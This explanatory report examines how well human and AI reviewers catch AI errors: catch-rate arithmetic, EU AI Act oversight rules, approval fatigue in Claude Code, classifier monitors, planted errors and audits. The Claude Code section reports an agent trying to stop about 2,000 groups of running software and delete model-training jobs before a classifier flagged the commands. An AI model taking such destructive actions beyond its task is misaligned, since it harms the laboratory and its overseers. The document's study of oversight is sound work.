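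Checking an AI-drafted message to a patient may take a doctor longer than writing one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with what clinicians write. The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. When a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

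The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing such drafts than writing their own replies. However, they measured how much of the text needed changing and have not yet measured how long the editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thought a draft could take longer than starting from scratch if 75% of its text needed changing, and guessed that this share must fall below 30% for a substantial benefit. Training the AI on how individual physicians write reduced editing by 26%.

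If checking a draft properly takes longer than writing the reply, the physician can write the reply without it. Sending the draft unchecked would be even faster, but the time saved would come from accepting the risk of an error, not from the AI doing the work well.

### Making checks cheaper

The formula implies that people should check more when checking takes less effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), before LLMs were in wide use. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often whether or not the AI explained them. On hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI explained them. Over-reliance fell further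 when explanations were easier to understand, and also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

These results suggest that people who accept AI answers unchecked are partly responding to the effort and rewards of checking. They do not show that people weigh these correctly, and mazes are unusually easy to check. In Kim's experiment with factual questions, explanations had the opposite effect, probably because people could not use them to confirm the facts.

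Links to independent sources can make a check cheaper for professionals. In the contract example, if links cut the cost of the check from $50 to $30, the check would be worth doing at an error rate of 1%, where the lawyer would otherwise skip it.

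## How much safety does a human reviewer add, and what would raise it?

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to stop an AI's mistakes before they do harm. The safety this adds depends mainly on how much of the work the reviewer checks and what share of the errors in it they find. At plausible values for both, most errors still get through.

### How many errors remain after review

In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer opens 48% of the outputs, which include about 24 of the wrong ones, and catches 60% of the errors there. That removes about 14 errors and leaves 36, so the error rate falls from 5% to 3.6%. In general,

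remaining error rate = *e* × (1 − *o* × *f*)

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *o* is the share of outputs the reviewer opens and *f* is the share of errors they find in those outputs. Here the reviewer catches 29% of all errors (0.48 × 0.60).

The 48% is the share of developers in Sonar's survey who completely agreed that they always check AI code, not the share of outputs that get checked. The 60% is a guess. A catch rate of 29% is close to what some experiments found. Physicians in Biro's study caught about a third of the faulty draft messages, and students in Skitka's study ignored about a third of their aid's wrong instructions. Law students in Worledge's study, who had the evidence in the case file in front of them, did much better.

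The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Errors caught | Errors left | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Reviewer opens every output | 30 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Reviewer finds 90% of the errors in opened outputs | 22 | 28 | 2.8% |
| Reviewer opens 48% of outputs, containing 80% of the errors | 24 | 26 | 2.6% |
| AI makes half as many errors | 7 | 18 | 1.8% |
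| Second reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's | 25 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Second reviewer with the same blind spots | 15 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Two reviewers who each open only 30% | 16 | 34 | 3.4% |

Halving the AI's errors helps more than persuading the reviewer to open everything, if the reviewer stays just as careful. But the reviewer may become less careful, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

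The example also leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces. The 480 outputs they open include 456 correct ones. If they reject 5% of these and replace a quarter of those with something wrong, they add about six errors, and the net gain falls from 14 to about nine.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, a second reviewer with the same habits would catch 29% of the remaining 36 errors, or about ten more. But two lawyers with similar training may both open the drafts that look rough and skip the polished ones. The second lawyer then sees only the ten or so errors that the first missed in the rough drafts, which are probably the hardest to spot. If she finds a tenth of them, she removes one error.

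People may also check less when they know that somebody else is checking. If two reviewers each open a random 30% of the outputs, 34 errors remain, hardly fewer than the 36 that remain with a single, more diligent reviewer. In *Lacey*, the case involving two law firms, apparently nobody at either firm checked the research.

A second reviewer adds more safety by checking something different from the first. For example, one lawyer could look up every quotation in a brief while another, who has not read the brief, searches for precedents against the client's position. The second lawyer could find a precedent missing from the brief that neither would notice by reading the draft.

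### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, but generally not a lawyer's drafting tool or a programmer's coding assistant. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Article calls automation bias.

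When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees the first one's verdict may simply agree with it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a duty to train staff, so companies must now take measures to support staff in understanding AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

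Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that making reviewers aware of automation bias will do much to reduce it. Psychologists explain the bias mainly as a problem of attention, which depends on tiredness, workload, task difficulty and screen design. The company that sells an AI system controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload. Article 14 of the Act explicitly gives only the seller a duty concerning awareness, and sellers may treat it as a duty to display a notice.

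The experiments on trained physicians and on general notices, described earlier, support this criticism.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. One bad decision does not establish that an overseer was biased, so a regulator would need a series of decisions and the right answer to each. In hiring, even the seller and the employer may disagree about what result is fair. Testing each oversight arrangement by experiment could solve this. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to find it too costly for every high-risk system. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argues for making such tests compulsory.

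### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm.

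The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hospital would normally refuse an AI that is wrong 8% of the time, but buys it because clinicians will review its output. If they catch 29% of the errors, 5.7% of the output is still wrong, compared with 5% for an AI with a 5% error rate and no reviewer. When something goes wrong, the hospital can also blame the clinician who approved the output.

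Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification democratically.

Others think organisations can make oversight work by designing it properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for overseers: the power to prevent harm, enough knowledge to see when and how to act, enough self-control to act, and the intention to act. The K&L Gates lawyers had the power to correct the brief in *Lacey* but did not know that an AI had produced the research. A tired doctor may have the power and the knowledge but lack the self-control to examine a fiftieth draft properly.

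Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control. They propose spreading it over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct individual reports, developers would watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer could order changes to the system. The developers might notice a pattern of errors that no radiologist could see from single cases. Gaube and colleagues would judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, not by whether a person was present. They do not test whether their framework reduces errors.

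Human oversight can serve purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, also links it to accountability and empathy. A rejected loan applicant may want a person to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision, even if that person catches few errors. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it isn't evidence that they make the AI's output safer.

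Green's demand for evidence before adoption is compatible with all of these replies. Green wrote about government, but the demand also suits professional work. Before a hospital buys an AI tool for writing notes and relies on clinicians to correct them, it could measure how many errors the clinicians catch.

### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person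 they chose had done well at the arithmetic or repaid more of the loan.

One group chose without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no gender preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is further evidence that knowing about an AI's bias does not protect people from it.

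However, the participants often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow an algorithm) rather than automation bias. The participants' choices were probably less biased than the generic AI's would have been alone, but they reduced its bias by ignoring much of its advice, good and bad, rather than by finding and rejecting the biased part.

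The payments may also have affected the result. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did, and nobody was paid for being fair. In interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. An employer that wants its staff to correct a biased AI would at least have to tell them that fairness comes before the AI's grade.

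### Approving what an agent does

When an AI works as an agent, the reviewer often approves actions instead of finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands that delete files or change a live system, and it traditionally asked for permission before each one. Anthropic says people use it for an average of 20 hours a week. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

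Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most of the requested actions are probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan involves one substantial decision, but it also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

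Anthropic then measured how often people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors in the opening example, the error rate would fall from 5% to 4.3%.

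The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

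Many users had already stopped approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic data on how approval habits change with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user automatically approves every action | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

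Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But Claude Code required manual approval by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped using the tool before they became experienced.

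Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety checking, because users often interrupt for other reasons. In 32% of interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works only if the user is watching and the action is reversible. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude's work steps lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

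Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its study of testers supports that view for long series of routine requests, but does not show that approval is useless for a few serious ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This matters especially at AI laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code, including the programs that train, test and monitor new models. If a reviewer approves a faulty safety test, the laboratory may misjudge every model it runs the test on. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its work with Claude Code. In one session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and to delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips. An AI classifier flagged the commands before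 they ran, so preventing such an accident depends first on one AI catching another's mistake.

### Planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in their ordinary work and counting how many they find. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, and Anthropic with commands. A law firm could add a false quotation to one draft in 50 and remove it before filing if nobody noticed.

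Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. If 1% of drafts contain a real error and a supervisor plants errors in another 4%, one draft in 20 will contain an error instead of one in 100. If the research on rare targets also applies to text, reviewers would miss a smaller share of the errors.

The main difficulty is planting enough errors. The supervisor would have to plant about 92 to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, so a small practice might have to combine results from several reviewers over many months. Somebody also has to invent realistic errors and make sure that none reaches a court or a patient.

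The results can mislead if the planted errors differ from the AI's real ones. A firm that plants only invented cases will learn how well its lawyers look up citations, but not whether they notice when a brief misstates a real case. Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like and search for those.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a second person fully checks a sample of work that a reviewer has already approved. Unlike planting errors, this measures how many of the AI's real errors the reviewer missed.

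But small audits give imprecise results. In the opening example, an audit of 100 approved outputs would find about four errors if the auditor missed none, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a related example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two defective items, so one missed defect would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. An auditor can get a better estimate by sampling more of the risky items and adjusting the results for their overrepresentation.

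Audits remove few errors directly. An auditor who checked 5% of the approved outputs and found 90% of the errors in them would remove fewer than two of the 36. Audits are useful mainly because they show which kinds of error get through, and they may also encourage reviewers to be careful because someone may look at their work. But an audit can give false reassurance if the auditor tends to miss the same errors as the reviewer. To reduce this risk, the auditor can start from the original sources without seeing the reviewer's conclusions.

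### Personal accountability

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding reviewers accountable costs much less than hiring another one. In the cost-benefit formula, it increases the reviewer's share of the loss from an error.

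But the lawyers in the court cases were already accountable. LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury and still opened none of the cases it cited. Accountability may lead to more checking when people expect someone to look at their work, as participants in an experiment do, than when they face a severe but unlikely penalty. If so, it would work best together with audits.

Accountability can also be unfair. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it. If a hospital gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve each draft, threatening discipline won't give the doctor more time to check it. A doctor who fears blame may also reject correct output or approve whatever is easiest to defend later.

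### Loosening review as a record grows

Another option is to check everything at first and then check less as the AI builds a good record. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review each decision after it is made. After that, they check a weekly sample.

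The pilot is too new to show whether this is safe. If physicians find every error, the earlier calculation for clean records implies that 100 prescriptions with no errors found would rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. If they find only 29% of errors, as in the opening example, 500 would rule out only rates above about 2.1%. It would therefore make sense to test how many planted errors the physicians catch before relying on the record.

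This approach is expensive during the initial period of full review and costs less afterwards. But review would have to become stricter again whenever the company updated the AI or a different group of patients started using it.

Jarmak recommends a similar approach for programming agents, extending their authority for one type of action at a time. A good record of editing documentation would not count towards permission to change a database, and some actions would always need a person's approval. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, because people would read fewer requests and each one would matter more. Jarmak bases this advice on a review of research and practice, not on a trial.

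### Machine-checked proofs

For some software, a computer can do the checking. A programmer or an AI writes a precise statement of what the program must do and a proof that it does so. A separate program then verifies each step of the proof, without the lapses that fatigue can cause in a human reviewer. The reviewer has to read only the statement, which may be much shorter than the code.

Such proofs used to take enormous effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs.

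The weak point of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof could establish beyond doubt that the weather-station program from earlier averages all the non-empty readings, and the temperature would still be wrong. Somebody who knows the station has to notice that the statement is wrong. Proof is also of little use for work that nobody can define precisely. A computer can confirm that a quotation appears in a judgment, but there is no formal definition of a fair summary of what the judge decided.

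### AI reviewers with different weaknesses

An AI reviewer is cheap and does not tire, so it can check everything. In Anthropic's study, the classifier caught dangerous commands equally well however long the session lasted. But a classifier could score 100% on this measure by blocking every command, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the study, so it is unclear how many safe commands this one would have blocked.

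Adding the human testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so commands that look harmless to an AI may often look harmless to people too.

Human reviewers add more safety when they focus on the cases that are difficult for an AI. In a study of fact-checking, Jain and colleagues had the AI judge each sentence 50 times and used how often its answers agreed as a measure of its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when confidence was high and used the majority view of several people when it was low.

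| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The last arrangement removed about 29% of the AI's errors, the same share as the reviewer removed in the opening example. But people judged only 15% of the sentences, while that reviewer had to open 48% of the outputs. The arrangement worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest (71.3% compared with 60.5%).

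This approach cannot catch the AI's confident errors. By these accuracy figures, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and no person reviewed about 125 of those. An organisation using such a system would therefore also have to audit a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.
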